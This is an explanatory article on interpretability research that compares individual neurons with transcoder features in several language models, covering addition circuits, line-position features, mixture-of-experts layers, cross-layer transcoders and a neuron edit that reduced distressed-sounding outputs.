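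Transcoders are meant to make this kind of separation, and the Jacobian score would barely reflect it. But this example covers one word in one layer, and the Gemma Scope transcoder for the same layer had only neuron features in its graph for this prompt, including one that mixed "red" with "transparent". Researchers can also get the separation without a transcoder. Shabalin and Piotrowski took 50 random neurons, recorded which other neurons were active alongside each one, and grouped its activations with k-means, a standard clustering method. A judge could tell the groups apart 93.3% of the time, compared with 93.7% for groups based on transcoder features. If that holds up, researchers could keep the original neurons and work out which meaning applies from the other neurons active at the same time.

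### Addition and other shared cases

Some behaviours that researchers had explained with one kind of unit are visible in the other as well. Feucht and colleagues (2026) had traced two-digit addition in Llama 3.1 8B to 28 neurons in layer 18, which write into a small set of directions. Shabalin and Piotrowski looked for transcoder features that write into the same directions. In the widest of the released transcoders for this layer they found 87, of which 63 closely matched neurons in their writing directions and 24 matched less well. They then subtracted these features' contributions from the layer's output:

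| What they removed | Accuracy on addition |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 94.3% |
| 28 original neurons | 23.6% |
| All 87 features | 30.6% |
| 63 neuron-like features | 75.2% |
| 24 other features | no noticeable change |

The main text attributes the fall to 30.6% to removing the neuron-like features, but the appendix shows that it required removing all 87 features. Removing only the neuron-like ones caused a 19-point drop. Removing only the other 24 caused no drop, which led the researchers to consider them artifacts of incomplete training, but removing them along with the neuron-like features caused a further 45-point drop. One explanation is that the model tolerates losing part of the signal for the sum but not nearly all of it. If so, the 24 features write something that the model uses, even if they are poor descriptions of any unit inside it.

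Other features track how far along a line of text the model is, which helps determine when it breaks the line. Researchers at Anthropic found such features in Claude 3.5 Haiku. In layer 20 of Gemma 3 4B, seven of the eight clearest ones peaked at the same position as a single neuron. Across all layers, though, only 27 of 142 candidates were neuron features, partly because the search accepted many features without a sharp peak.

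Shabalin and Piotrowski also used a neuron graph to study how Gemma 3 27B can produce text that sounds distressed when a user keeps rejecting its answers to impossible puzzles. With the graph, they identified 41 neurons for things like apology and guilt, including the "apology" neuron in layer 41. When they multiplied these neurons' output weights by −4, the share of conversations that a judge rated as clearly distressed fell from 66% to 31%, while scores on two standard benchmarks hardly changed. They don't report making the same edit to other neurons, so we can't tell how much of the effect depends on which neurons they chose.

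### Early layers, experts and cross-layer features

Most of this evidence comes from the later layers of ordinary dense models. In the first third of the layers, neuron features made up at most a third of the nodes in attribution graphs, and that share fell as the researchers pruned more heavily. The word-pair results also come from early layers. If computation in superposition is most common there, as earlier work suggested, transcoders may be worth using in early layers even if neurons are good enough in later ones.

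Mixture-of-experts models pose a different problem because they have so many neurons. One layer of Qwen3.5-35B-A3B has 131,584, or about 263,000 poles, which is roughly the number of features in a typical transcoder. An ideal transcoder of that size could give every pole its own feature and gain nothing, but the one that Shabalin and Piotrowski trained had matching features for only 25.6% of the neurons. They advise against transcoders with fewer than four times as many features as neurons, which in practice rules out transcoders for these models. The advice is reasonable given the compute that larger transcoders require, but it rests on one layer of one model. Neurons in mixture-of-experts models may also be more specialized. In Gemma 4 26B-A4B, neurons in the experts matched the word pair in 20.1% of cases, far more often than neurons in dense models.

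For cross-layer transcoders (CLTs), the study has only preliminary results from two small models. For each feature, the researchers measured what share of the squared length of its writing directions goes to later layers. A feature that writes a vector of length 1 to its own layer and one of length 2 to a later layer has a share of 80%. Features with a higher share tended to resemble individual neurons less, with correlations from −0.59 to −0.93. Shabalin and Piotrowski take this as a sign that cross-layer connections are not faithful to the original model, which would fit the shortcuts in the true-or-false network. But a CLT feature that correctly gathers one concept from neurons in several layers should not resemble any single neuron either. To distinguish these two explanations, researchers could look for a few neurons in different layers whose combined output matches the feature's, then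 apply the silencing test for cross-layer superposition to those neurons.
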